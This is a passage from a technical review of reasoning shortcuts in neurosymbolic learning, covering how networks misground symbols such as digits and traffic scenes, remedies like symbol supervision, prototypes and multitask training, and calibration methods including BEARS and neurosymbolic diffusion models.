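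The tool assumes that the network reads symbols separately, because the formula would otherwise be far too large for current solvers. Its count may therefore be much too low for a network that sees the whole image. The count is also not a probability, because it gives every relabelling the same weight, whereas training can strongly favour some of them, as the cat and bird experiments showed.

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, developed a method that checks whether a task has any shortcuts. Most of their theory covers one-to-one relabellings, in which no two outputs of the network get the same label. They first considered a simple test that exchanges two labels in a relabelling that fits and checks whether the result still fits. If it does, the task has a shortcut, but the test misses shortcuts in some tasks.

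Their counterexample has three outputs with the intended labels 0, 1 and 2. The rules require the second label to be one step after the first and the third to be one step after the second, counting in a circle so that 0 follows 2. Swapping any two labels breaks a rule, but moving all three by one or two steps around the circle does not, so (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) are shortcuts that the swap test misses.

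Another of their examples has four outputs, for images of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and two rules. The labels for the images of 0 and 3 must add up to 3, and so must the labels for the images of 1 and 2. Eight one-to-one relabellings fit:

| Image of 0 | Image of 1 | Image of 2 | Image of 3 | Still fits if the image of 1 must get label 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | yes (correct) |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | no |
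| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | no |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | no |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | no |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | yes |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | no |

Takemura and colleagues write in their introduction that fixing the label of the image of 1 reduces the eight relabellings to four, but the table shows that only two remain, and a worked example in the appendix of the extended version also gives two. Four would be right if different images could share a label, but then the starting number would be 16 instead of eight. Fixing the label of the image of 0 as well leaves only the correct relabelling, so two labels are enough to determine all four meanings.

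The checking procedure gives the rules and the intended relabelling to a logic solver. The solver confirms that the intended relabelling obeys the rules, then excludes it and searches for another that obeys them. If it finds none, the task has no shortcuts of the kind it searched for. If it finds one, a repair procedure picks an output on which the shortcut and the intended relabelling differ, fixes that output to its intended label, and checks again. The repair always ends because each round removes at least one shortcut, but it may fix more outputs than necessary.

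Takemura and colleagues also proved that these problems are hard in general. Checking that a proposed shortcut fits is quick, but showing that none exists is coNP-complete, as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Counting shortcuts is #P-complete, as hard as counting a formula's solutions, and finding the smallest repair from a given list of options is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves such problems efficiently in every case, although many individual cases are easy.

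They tested both procedures on eight tasks from rsbench:

| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts if labels may repeat | One-to-one shortcuts | Outputs fixed by the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sums of digits 0 to 4 (MNIST-Half) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Even-odd sums | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Digit equations (MNIST-Math) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
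| SDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | failed |
| CLE4EVR (pairs of objects) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | failed |
| Kandinsky (patterns of shapes) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |

Each search took about half a second or less, partly because it stopped at 10,000 relabellings. The results for exclusive-or and the even-odd sums match the counts above.

The MNIST-Half task has no one-to-one shortcuts, but a network can get every training sum right by reading 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, which gives 2 and 4 the same label. Ordinary training doesn't prevent a network from merging digits like this, and DeepProbLog did so in the even-odd experiments. A certificate that covers only one-to-one relabellings is therefore not enough for a network trained in the ordinary way.

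For the last four tasks, Takemura and colleagues replaced the training data with two to eight hand-made examples and shrank Kandinsky from 18 outputs to eight. Real data would add constraints and could remove many of the shortcuts, so the large shortcut counts are weak evidence about the full datasets. The repairs for BDD-OIA and Kandinsky fixed every output, which would have removed all shortcuts even without rules.

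The two failures are puzzling because each round of the repair, as the paper describes it, fixes an output that was still free. For 21 outputs, 21 rounds should always be enough, yet the procedure failed on SDD-OIA within a limit of 100. The paper attributes this to the weakness of the task's rules, but weak rules can't be the whole explanation, and the program may have differed from the published description. When the procedure chose outputs at random, it repaired CLE4EVR in 80% of runs but failed on BDD-OIA.

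### When the system learns the rules too

All these results take the rules as given. If the system learns the rules along with the symbols, a wrong rule can cancel out a wrong reading of the symbols. For example, a network could read every digit $d$ as $9 - d$ if the system also learned that the answer is 18 minus the sum of its readings. It would read a 4 and a 5 as a 5 and a 4, and a 3 and a 2 as a 6 and a 7, but every answer would be right. The ordinary rule of addition would have exposed the error on the second pair, because 6 + 7 is 13, not 5.

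In the two-bit exclusive-or, 16 relabellings of the symbol combinations give the right answers when the rule is fixed. If the rule can instead be any of the 16 that assign 0 or 1 to each of the four combinations, 168 pairs of a relabelling and a rule give the right answers. Eight of these pairs, including the intended one, do no more than swap the two bits or reverse the meaning of a bit, and a person who noticed could correct that by renaming the symbols. The other 160 scramble or merge combinations in ways that renaming the bits can't undo.

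In 2025, Bortolotti and colleagues called such combinations of unintended symbols and rules "joint reasoning shortcuts" and studied them in concept bottleneck models whose final step is learned. Takemura and colleagues report that Bortolotti's group proved a counterpart to the result for fixed rules: if no joint shortcuts remain among the relabellings that always give the same scene the same labels, none remain among those that spread probability over several labels. This condition is harder to meet than with fixed rules, because the training data must determine the rules as well as the symbols.

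### What the theorems take for granted

The guarantees assume that the rules are correct and that the symbols capture everything in the image that affects the answer. The inconsistent left-turn annotations in BDD-OIA violate this. A network trained on such annotations can improve its score by predicting a symbol for something that isn't in the image, so even a count of zero would not prevent this error.

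The counting formula also assumes that each image determines its true symbols, and that each combination of symbols has exactly one right answer. The first assumption fails if a parked van hides a pedestrian. The second fails if a police officer waves some cars through a red light and the system has no symbol for the officer, because the same symbols then go with "stop" in one image and "go" in another. Marconato and colleagues proved that when the second assumption fails, there can be hedging shortcuts that aren't mixtures of the ones the formula counts, and that these may be the only solutions with the best possible score.

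Someone also has to know the intended meaning. This is trivial for handwritten digits, and Takemura and colleagues' procedure takes the correct relabelling as an input. For "pedestrian", someone must decide whether the symbol covers a person in a wheelchair or a cyclist pushing a bicycle. The formula doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it can't be used to detect that a network classifies them differently than intended.

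## Which remedies restore the intended meaning, and what do they cost?

Remedies for misgrounding either give training information that the answers lack or limit what the network can learn. Counting the relabellings that still fit the training data after a remedy is applied shows what the remedy can achieve in principle, but in experiments training often achieves less.

### Labelling the symbols

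Symbol supervision adds a term to the loss that penalises the network for each labelled symbol it gets wrong:

$$\text{loss} = -\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{image}) - \sum_{i \in I} \log p(c_i = g_i \mid \text{image})$$

Here $I$ is the set of labelled symbols and $g_i$ is the true value of symbol $i$. The set can be small. In the car example with two symbols, 27 relabellings fit the answers. If annotators label only "pedestrian" in every image, four remain, three of them wrong. In those three, when a pedestrian is present, the network sometimes reports a red light that isn't there or misses one that is. None of these errors would endanger anyone in front of the ambulance, because its emergency rule uses only "pedestrian".

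Labelling every symbol in only some kinds of scene is riskier. Suppose the annotators label both symbols, but only in images with a lone pedestrian or a lone red light. Three relabellings remain, because the network can still report a scene with both as a pedestrian only, a red light only, or both, all of which lead to "stop". If it reports only the red light, the ambulance drives at the pedestrian. Marconato and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, annotators would have to label examples of every combination of symbols. BDD-OIA has about two million, although many can't occur on a road.

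Far fewer labels are enough if each label fixes a symbol's meaning in every image. Takemura and colleagues proved that, in favourable cases, the number needed then grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible readings. If each label rules out half the remaining readings, ten labels can single out one reading from a thousand. In the worst case, someone must label every symbol on which the readings differ.

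The main drawback of labelling symbols is the time it takes annotators, since a BDD-OIA image needs 21 symbol labels instead of four answers. Developers can reduce this time by labelling only the symbols the system is least certain about, or by having a pretrained model supply the labels, though the model adds errors of its own.

### One labelled example per symbol

Prototypes make a few labels go further. The network turns each image into a point in an abstract space, and the average position of a symbol's labelled examples becomes its prototype. The closer a new image lies to a prototype, the more probable that symbol is:

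$$p(c \mid \text{image}) = \frac{e^{-d_c^2}}{\sum_{c'} e^{-d_{c'}^2}}$$

where $d_c$ is the distance to the prototype of $c$. If an image has a squared distance of 1 to the prototype for 4 and 3 to the prototype for 5, the network considers a 4 about seven times as probable as a 5.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, combined prototypes with the usual training on answers and rules, so the distance between an input and each symbol's prototype affects how strongly a broken rule changes that symbol. In their example, the input is a photograph of a dog, and the rules classify dogs and cats as mammals, ducks as birds and sharks as fish. With prototypes, the size of the training signal is about 2.0 for "dog", 0.3 for "cat", 0.25 for "duck" and 0.0005 for "shark". In an ordinary network it is about 1.0 for all four, so the photograph's resemblance to a dog does not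 affect which symbol training changes most.

With one labelled example per symbol, DeepProbLog's F1 score for the symbols rose from 4 to 96 on the even-odd digit sums and from 25 to 94 on Kand-Logic, a task with patterns of coloured shapes. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also proved that prototypes reduce the number of shortcuts, but the proof assumes that all images of a symbol lie closest to the same prototype, even if that prototype has the wrong name. This assumption rules out merged symbols, so the labelled example only has to correct the names. The assumption is plausible for handwritten digits but much less so for "pedestrian" in a street photograph, where a labelled example also contains cars, lights and buildings.

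Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, addressed a different cost, the need to design a differentiable logical loss for each new task. Their method, Soft-PNet, starts from a stored list of symbol combinations that obey the rules. For each training example, it keeps several combinations that give the recorded answer, weights them by how well they match the prototypes, and trains the network towards the weighted average. They compared it with soft grounding, an earlier method that also searches through valid combinations but relies on the network's own guesses to choose between them. The table gives the percentage each method got right, averaged over ten runs:

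| Method | Even-odd sums: digits | Sudoku: digits | Sudoku: boards | Kand-Logic: symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft grounding, no labelled examples | 27 | 32 | 76 | – |
| Prototypes with Semantic Loss | 85 | 99 | 91 | 91 |
| Soft-PNet | 96 | 99 | 90 | 90 |

In this version of Sudoku, the system only has to classify a completed 4 × 4 board as valid or invalid. Consistently swapping the digits never changes the answer, so all 24 ways of assigning the four digits to their images fit the training data, no matter how many boards it contains. Labelled examples of three digits would be enough to identify the intended assignment, since the fourth follows by elimination.

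Soft-PNet's clearest advantage is on the even-odd sums, where the older prototype method's results varied widely (a standard deviation of 17 points) because some runs still ended in shortcuts. On Sudoku, its main benefit was speed, as each pass through the data took 21.5 seconds instead of 43.4. In Galván-López and colleagues' table, keeping only one candidate combination per board did more damage to Soft-PNet than removing the labelled examples, although they write that removing the examples did the most. The F1 score for boards fell from 88 to 3 with only one combination and to 32 without the examples.

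### Adding rules

Another option is to add a rule that the wrong symbols would break. For the car, Marconato and colleagues suggest a rule that a signal can't be red and green at once. A network that reports pedestrians as red lights would then break the rule whenever someone crosses at a green light.

This works only if "green light" already has the right meaning, and the stop rule doesn't ensure that. A network can satisfy the new rule by never reporting a green light. Six kinds of scene are possible if no signal is both red and green, and the extra rule reduces the relabellings that fit from 5,184 to 1,024. Labelling "green light" as well leaves 27. Under one of these, the network also reports a pedestrian at every red light, which breaks no rule because pedestrians can cross at any light. With this network, the ambulance would stop unnecessarily at red lights, but it would not drive at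 anyone.

Adding rules doesn't require annotators, but an expert has to find a true rule that separates the symbols. Sometimes no such rule exists; for example, nobody can add a rule to ordinary addition without changing what addition means.

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* reports an experiment on this remedy. It encodes rules as rows of a matrix, with a separate entry for each logical statement, so that a broken rule sends a training signal directly to the outputs responsible. The task starts with four equations, 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6, and the researchers then added more. The table shows the percentage of digits each system recognised:

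| Equations | Matrix method | NeurASP | Logic Tensor Networks | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | 41.1 | 41.1 | 19.1 | 0.2 |
| Plus 0 + 2 = 2 | 68.3 | 97.4 | 19.1 | 0.2 |
| Plus 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 19.1 | 0.2 |

NeurASP, an older system that connects a network to a logic solver, matched or outperformed the new method in the first two rows. The score of 41.1% is what a shortcut would produce. The original equations determine the labels for 0 and 1, which make up 41% of the standard test images of these five digits, but both possible shortcuts mislabel every 2, 3 and 4.

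Once the training data include 0 + 2 = 2, only the correct reading fits, so the other low scores, those of Logic Tensor Networks and DeepProbLog in the last two rows, are failures of training rather than reasoning shortcuts. The rules as printed in the paper also name the digits behind each sum, so the rule for 5 accepts only a 2 and a 3. Taken literally, this amounts to symbol supervision and would rule out every shortcut from the start, which is hard to reconcile with 41.1%. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how well these systems train than about what extra rules can do.

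The paper also repeats the test for vacuous satisfaction in which the network has to learn what a 6 looks like from a rule about rotated 9s. The matrix method recognised 92.3% of the 6s, and a system called DeepStochLog recognised 97.7%. The earlier remedy that weights the two halves of the rule recognised none, although its inventors had reported 98.8% in their experiment, so its success seems to depend heavily on details of the training.

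### Training on several tasks at once

A second task can separate symbols that the first confuses. In the two earlier training examples, a 4 and a 5 are labeled with their sum, 9, and a 3 and a 2 with theirs, 5. If one network reads each digit separately, sixty readings fit these sums. Suppose the annotators also record the products, 20 and 6.

A sum and a product together determine two numbers but not their order. The first pair must therefore be a 4 and a 5, and the second a 2 and a 3, which leaves four readings:

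| Image of 4 | Image of 5 | Image of 3 | Image of 2 | Sums | Products | Is the first digit larger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 9, 5 | 20, 6 | no, yes (correct) |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9, 5 | 20, 6 | yes, yes |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 9, 5 | 20, 6 | no, no |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9, 5 | 20, 6 | yes, no |

The overview by Marconato and colleagues states that only the intended reading fits both the sums and the products, but the last three rows are counterexamples. Adding a third task, deciding whether the first digit is larger, rules them out. The products are still needed, since 15 readings fit the sums and the comparison.

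More examples of the original task can be just as effective. If the training data also include 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, the sums alone determine all four digits. 5 + 5 = 10 determines 5, which determines 4 and 3, and 3 determines 2. This works for addition but not for the car's rule.

In 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained networks jointly on the sums and products of three other pairs of digits. All three methods achieved F1 scores between 98 and 99.8 for the symbols, far higher than when trained on either task alone.

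The extra task needs its own recorded answers and must distinguish the right symbols. For the car, the ambulance's emergency rule is a good choice because training on both rules leaves the same four relabellings as labelling "pedestrian" directly.

### Reading objects separately

Processing each object separately prevents the network from confusing one object's symbols with another's. It needs no extra labels if the input already consists of separate images, as with pairs of digits. It removed every shortcut in the experiments that covered all combinations. It can also reduce the data needed, because one network learns from all the objects.

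It doesn't prevent confusion between symbols that describe the same object, such as its colour and shape, and Marconato and colleagues report that it did not prevent all shortcuts in the tasks with coloured shapes. In a street photograph, it also requires first locating the pedestrians and traffic lights, using either hand-drawn boxes, which are seldom available, or an object detector, which makes its own errors. A detector that can distinguish pedestrians from traffic lights has also already learned much of what the system was supposed to learn.

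### Remedies that use no labels

Four other remedies change the training objective without adding labels:

- **Reconstruction** trains a second network, the decoder, to redraw the image from the symbols. If the perception network reports both 3 and 5 as 4, the decoder can't tell which to draw.
- **Contrastive learning** trains the network to give the same symbols to altered copies of an image, such as slightly shifted ones, and different symbols to different images.
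- **Entropy terms** reward the network for using all the values of a symbol about equally often, averaged over many images.
- **Smoothing** prevents the network from becoming too certain about any combination of symbols.

The first three mainly discourage merging. None of the four can correct the swap between "pedestrian" and "red light", because exchanging the two names does not change how well the image can be redrawn, how consistent the symbols are, how evenly the network uses them or how certain the network is.

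Smoothing can even leave a merged meaning in place. For any scene that requires a stop, a network could assign a probability of one half to a pedestrian alone and one half to a red light alone. This would be as uncertain as smoothing requires, yet "stop" would have probability 1. DeepProbLog can't represent this mixture because it treats the symbols as independent. If each symbol has a probability of one half, "stop" has a probability of only 0.75, so smoothing makes the answers worse.

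Entropy terms assume that the values are about equally common, but in the even-odd data, 4 occurs in two of the sums and 2 in only one. Contrastive learning depends on choosing alterations that preserve the meaning. Turning a 6 upside down makes a 9, and mirroring a street scene turns a left-hand lane into a right-hand one. Of the four remedies, only reconstruction has been proven to reduce the number of shortcuts, but it also takes the most resources because it needs an additional network. For street scenes, it would probably need outlines of the objects too.

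Marconato and colleagues tested several remedies on the even-odd sums in 2023, with networks that already read each digit separately. These are the F1 scores for the symbols:

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy term | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Symbol labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction and symbol labels | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
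| Entropy term and symbol labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

No single remedy was enough. The entropy term partly worked with Logic Tensor Networks, but it lowered their score on the answers from 98 to 82.

The count of shortcuts for this task helps to explain why combinations of remedies work. Of the 35 shortcuts, 34 merge digits and one exchanges all the even digits with odd ones. A remedy that rules out merging leaves only the intended reading and the exchange, and a single labelled digit can then decide between them. Reconstruction with symbol labels should therefore also have worked, but it had almost no effect for two of the three methods. One possible reason is that the network also passes the decoder a description of the handwriting's style. The proof assumes that this description contains no information about which digit was written. If it does contain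 such information, the decoder can redraw a 3 and a 5 correctly even when they share a symbol.

The runs with symbol labels alone did poorly. Labels for every digit would leave only the correct reading, so these runs evidently had too few labels, or gave them too little weight, to overcome the shortcut.

### Learning first, naming later

If the network has learned the right categories but their names are wrong, its developers can compare its outputs with a few labelled images and correct the names in the program. This would completely repair the car's swapped symbols, but it can't repair merged ones.

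Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, used a similar idea to get SATNet to solve visual Sudoku without the leaked digit labels. They first sorted the digit images into nine groups by appearance alone and trained a small classifier to reproduce the groups. They then trained SATNet to learn both the rules of Sudoku and which group corresponded to which digit. It learned the digits from the puzzle solutions, which give the contents of the empty cells as numbers. At this stage the system filled only 22% of cells correctly, compared with 11% for guessing, but that was enough to match the groups to the digits. Ordinary training then completed the process.

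The system solved 64.8% of the puzzles, compared with 0% for the original SATNet without leaked labels and 66.5% with them. Topan and colleagues also found that SATNet often failed even with leaked labels, and traced these failures to faults in its code, including an error in calculating gradients.

The repair's success dropped sharply when fewer than about 88% of the images were in the right group, and four of ten grouping attempts fell below that. Digits are an unusually easy case because the most obvious visual difference between the images is the one that matters. Sorting street photographs by appearance might well separate day from night rather than scenes with pedestrians from scenes without them.

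### What happened on the driving data

The overview by Marconato and colleagues includes a table of which remedies have prevented shortcuts on which tasks. Its entries for BDD-OIA show how little evidence there is from realistic images:

| Remedy | Needs extra labels? | Proved to reduce the number of shortcuts? | Result on BDD-OIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol supervision | yes | yes | failed |
| Prototypes | yes | yes | failed |
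| Labels inferred from the answer | no | no | failed |
| Entropy terms | no | no | failed |
| Extra rules | no | no | not tested |
| Several tasks | yes | yes | not tested |
| Separate processing | no | yes | not tested |
| Reconstruction | no | yes | not tested |
| Contrastive learning | no | no | not tested |
| Smoothing | no | no | not tested |

"Failed" here means a remedy didn't prevent all shortcuts, though it may still have helped considerably. In the 2023 experiments by Marconato and colleagues, an entropy term raised DeepProbLog's F1 score for the symbols from 39.4 to 48.1 without making the answers worse. When symbol labels were already in use, it raised the score only from 60.5 to 61.7. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also report significant improvements from prototypes on BDD-OIA.

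The overview's table lists symbol supervision and reconstruction as preventing all shortcuts on digit sums, but it doesn't separate the versions of that task. On the even-odd version, neither was enough by itself.

No remedy has been shown to give a driving system fully correct symbols, and six of the ten have no result on this dataset. Galván-López and colleagues also leave this problem to future work. The dataset's poor annotations are part of the difficulty.

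### Is correct grounding enough?

A system that has learned the intended meanings still misreads some inputs. On the 4 × 4 Sudoku boards, Soft-PNet recognised 98.6% of the digits. If errors are independent, it reads all 16 cells correctly on about 80% of boards. A misread digit usually makes a valid board look invalid but rarely makes an invalid board look valid. If half the boards are valid, Soft-PNet should therefore classify about 90% of all boards correctly, which matches its measured accuracy.

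A system that also has to learn how to reason can fail in another way. In *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, Shahid and Rothe (2026) tested whether good symbols are enough for a system to solve new kinds of puzzle. They compared two versions of Logic Tensor Networks on pictures of number puzzles. One produced the whole solution in a single step. The other revised its solution repeatedly and was trained by comparing the result of every step with the correct solution. Both learned to recognise about 95% of the digits used in training.

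| Test | Single-step version | Step-by-step version |
|---|---|---|
| Digits that never occurred in training | 8% | 62% |
| New arithmetic rules | 22% | 52% |
| Puzzles that need longer chains of reasoning | 4% | 36% |

A third version also reasoned step by step but received the correct symbols instead of pictures. It solved fewer puzzles than the step-by-step version that had to read the pictures, so correct symbols did not guarantee good reasoning in this experiment. Shahid and Rothe suggest that learning from uncertain readings made the reasoning more robust.

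Shahid and Rothe conclude that grounding is necessary but not sufficient. The evidence that it is necessary is weaker than the evidence that it is not sufficient. In the test with new digits, the step-by-step version solved 31 of 50 puzzles even though it named almost none of the new digits correctly. According to the researchers, it could still tell the digits apart, which was enough to apply the rule that no digit may repeat.

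The comparison is also less direct than it sounds. They call the single-step version "grounding-only", but they trained it on complete puzzle solutions, so it did not learn only to read digits. It differs from the other version in its reasoning method. All the versions used learned, approximate reasoning, whereas a standard Sudoku solver given the correct digits and rules needs no training to find the solution. The result therefore matters for systems that learn to reason, and much less for the car, whose reasoner applies a handwritten rule exactly.

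### Choosing a remedy

If the input already comes in separate parts, reading them separately is the obvious first step, because it takes little effort and can remove many shortcuts. Covering more combinations in the training data also takes little effort when the rule is like addition, where a few well-chosen examples determine the meaning of every symbol. When the rule treats two symbols in exactly the same way, as the car's does, it is better to add something that distinguishes them.

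Prototypes give the best results for the least labelling when the symbols correspond to things that look clearly different, such as digits and simple shapes. A second task is a good option when its answers already exist, for example in a company that operates both cars and ambulances. Extra rules suit fields with well-established constraints, provided the other symbols in those rules have the right meaning. Reconstruction, contrastive learning and entropy terms are most useful against merging, combined with at least a few labels.

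Symbol supervision has the strongest evidence for street scenes, although it is expensive and only partly successful. Developers who can't afford to label everything could start with the symbols whose confusion would do the most harm. In the ambulance example, they would label pedestrians before traffic lights.

All of these choices also require some labelled images for testing, because a remedy can fail and still leave the answers as good as before. Reconstruction with Semantic Loss, for example, had an F1 score of 99.5 for the answers on the even-odd sums but 0.1 for the symbols.

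## Can a system tell which of its symbols are doubtful?

Developers who lack the resources to settle what every symbol means can still try to make the system's probabilities show which symbols to distrust. In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) call a system shortcut-aware if it assigns high confidence to symbols whose meaning training has settled and low confidence to the others. They also require the system to answer accurately without relying on expensive symbol labels.

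In the car example, if annotators have labelled "green light", only "pedestrian" and "red light" remain interchangeable. When a person crosses an otherwise empty street, a shortcut-aware system divides its probability between a pedestrian and a red light, and rules out a green light. It still outputs "stop" with full confidence, because both possibilities require stopping. It recognises pedestrians no better than before, but an engineer who wants to reuse its symbols in an ambulance can see which two need checking.

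### Confidence in the wrong symbols

Ordinary systems don't behave like this. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks on MNIST-Half, which uses sums of the digits 0 to 4. All three gave the right sum at least 90% of the time but recognised only about 43% of the digits.

To find out whether low confidence would have revealed this, the researchers used the expected calibration error. It groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy, so zero is ideal. The error for the symbols was about 0.7. (Full confidence at 43% accuracy would give only 0.57, so the researchers presumably scored the two digits of a pair together.) The error for the sums was 0.02 or less, so confidence in the answers did not reveal the problem with the symbols.

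DeepProbLog was also overconfident on the real dashcam images of BDD-OIA, where its calibration error for the symbols was 0.84.

### The independence assumption

Most of these systems compute a separate probability for each symbol and multiply them, as in the junction example. This saves a lot of computation: for the 21 symbols of BDD-OIA, the network outputs 21 numbers instead of one for each of about two million combinations. But it limits the kinds of doubt the system can represent.

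van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, demonstrate this with the exclusive-or of two handwritten bits, where a network can reverse 0 and 1 without changing any answer. If the images show a 1 and a 0, the answer is 1, and an honest system would give equal probability to (1,0) and (0,1). To be equally unsure about each bit, a system with independent symbols must give both a probability of 0.5, and multiplying these spreads the probability over all four combinations:

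| Bits | Answer | Honest doubt | Independent symbols at 0.5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Half the probability now goes to the wrong answer. If the two bits have probabilities $a$ and $b$ of being 1, then

$$p(\text{answer} = 1) = a(1-b) + (1-a)b$$

which reaches 1 only when one bit is certainly 1 and the other certainly 0. Training on the answers therefore pushes the network to commit to one reading. In the experiment, all 20 runs learned to give the right answers, but 11 of them learned the reversed bits, with high confidence.

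The problem extends beyond exclusive-or. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) had already proved that independent symbols can give the recorded answer a probability of 1 only if some of them are fixed at exactly 0 or 1, and those fixed values guarantee the answer whatever the remaining symbols are. For the car to be certain of "stop", either "pedestrian" or "red light" must have a probability of exactly 1, so the system cannot be unsure about both.

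This restriction doesn't apply to a symbol that the rule doesn't use. Without labels for "green light", the system could give it a probability of 0.5 without doing worse on the answers. A system that treats its symbols as independent can therefore represent doubt about a symbol that has no effect on the answer, but not about two symbols that can substitute for each other. Van Krieken and colleagues (2025) prove that such a system can represent every degree of doubt only if each scene has at most one wrong alternative, and that alternative differs from the truth in a single symbol.

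### A dispute about the cause

*Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* disputes the 2024 analysis. Its experiment used two handwritten digits to represent a red and a green light, with 1 for on and 0 for off. The system had to learn whether at most one light was on. A system that treated the two symbols as independent learned to read both lights correctly. When the researchers removed all the examples with both lights on, it marked both lights as off in every image. They concluded that the overconfidence came from leaving out these negative examples.

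van Krieken and colleagues reply that this task has no reasoning shortcuts. Only one combination breaks the constraint, both lights on, so those examples teach the network exactly what a lit light looks like. The reply is convincing, because the exclusive-or data include both answers and the networks were still overconfident.

The critics also point out that DeepProbLog can represent any distribution because it extends a full programming language. For example, a developer could add a hidden coin toss to the program to decide which of the two bits is the 1. Van Krieken and colleagues accept this but note that the standard benchmarks come with fixed programs without such additions.

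Dropping the independence assumption is not enough by itself to make a network well calibrated. When van Krieken and colleagues gave a network one output for each combination of bits, ordinary training still left a calibration error of 0.45. The error fell to 0.07 only with a loss that rewards assigning equal probability to every combination compatible with the recorded answer.

That loss can also create unwarranted doubt. In the traffic-light task, the training data is enough to determine every symbol. On this task, a network that predicts the second symbol after the first recognised 99.9% of the symbols with the ordinary loss and 88.8% with the equalising one. The equalising loss is computed from each recorded answer separately, so it encourages doubt between combinations of symbols even when other training examples would distinguish them.

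### BEARS: networks trained to disagree

BEARS, the method that Marconato and colleagues propose, trains several perception networks in turn and averages their outputs. Each new network $t$ maximises

$$\log p_t(\text{answer} \mid \text{image}) + \gamma_1\, \text{KL}\Big(p_t(c \mid \text{image}) \,\Big\|\, \tfrac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} p_j(c \mid \text{image})\Big) + \gamma_2\, H\big(p_t(c \mid \text{image})\big)$$

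The first term rewards correct answers. The second measures how much the network's symbols differ from the average of the networks so far, and the third rewards uncertainty within the network itself. The weights $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set the balance.

Suppose one network labels both pedestrians and red lights "red light", and another labels both "pedestrian". Each network always stops the car when it should, and so does their average, but the average gives "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of one half each. The networks agree about green lights, so the average is confident about them. The average doesn't treat the symbols as independent, even though each network does, which is how BEARS avoids the problem with exclusive-or.

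The table shows the calibration errors on MNIST-Half before and after applying BEARS:

| Method | Symbols, pairs seen in training | Symbols, new pairs | Answers, pairs seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.69 → 0.37 | 0.87 → 0.38 | 0.02 → 0.09 |
| Semantic Loss | 0.71 → 0.38 | 0.88 → 0.37 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.70 → 0.36 | 0.87 → 0.32 | 0.02 → 0.06 |

The researchers say that 0 is the only digit whose meaning this task determines, and it was also the only digit about which BEARS remained confident. An ordinary ensemble, whose members don't have to disagree about the symbols, reduced DeepProbLog's error only from 0.69 to 0.64. On BDD-OIA, BEARS reduced the error from 0.84 to 0.58. The improvements from BEARS are large, but a system with an error of 0.37 or 0.58 is still far too confident.

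Training time grows in proportion to the number of networks. Marconato and colleagues used five to ten, and argue that even two can help if their readings differ sharply.

### Diffusion models: filling in symbols step by step

A single network can also express this kind of doubt if it doesn't produce all its symbols at once. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) introduces models that start with every symbol hidden. The network fills in some symbols from the image, then uses the image and those values to fill in more, until none are hidden. Within each step it treats the symbols as independent, which keeps the computation manageable, but later values depend on earlier ones.

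In the exclusive-or example, the network can set the first bit to 0 or 1 with equal probability, then set the second bit to the opposite value. Both bits are uncertain, but the network never produces a pair with the wrong answer. To answer a question, the system draws many complete combinations, applies the rules to each, and takes the most common result.

During training, the program draws a combination that fits the recorded answer, hides part of it, and trains the network to restore the hidden part. Other terms in the loss reward correct answers and a wide spread over the combinations that fit. The researchers compared the calibration of the symbols with that of DeepProbLog, with and without BEARS:

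| Task | DeepProbLog | DeepProbLog with BEARS | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Even-odd sums | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| BDD-OIA | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

The diffusion model was far better than BEARS on digits but slightly worse on real driving images (BDD-OIA). The BDD-OIA figures differ greatly from those in the BEARS paper (0.84 and 0.58), so only comparisons within one study mean much. Both methods had an F1 score of about 19 for the BDD-OIA symbols, compared with 10 for DeepProbLog alone, so most of the symbols were still wrong.

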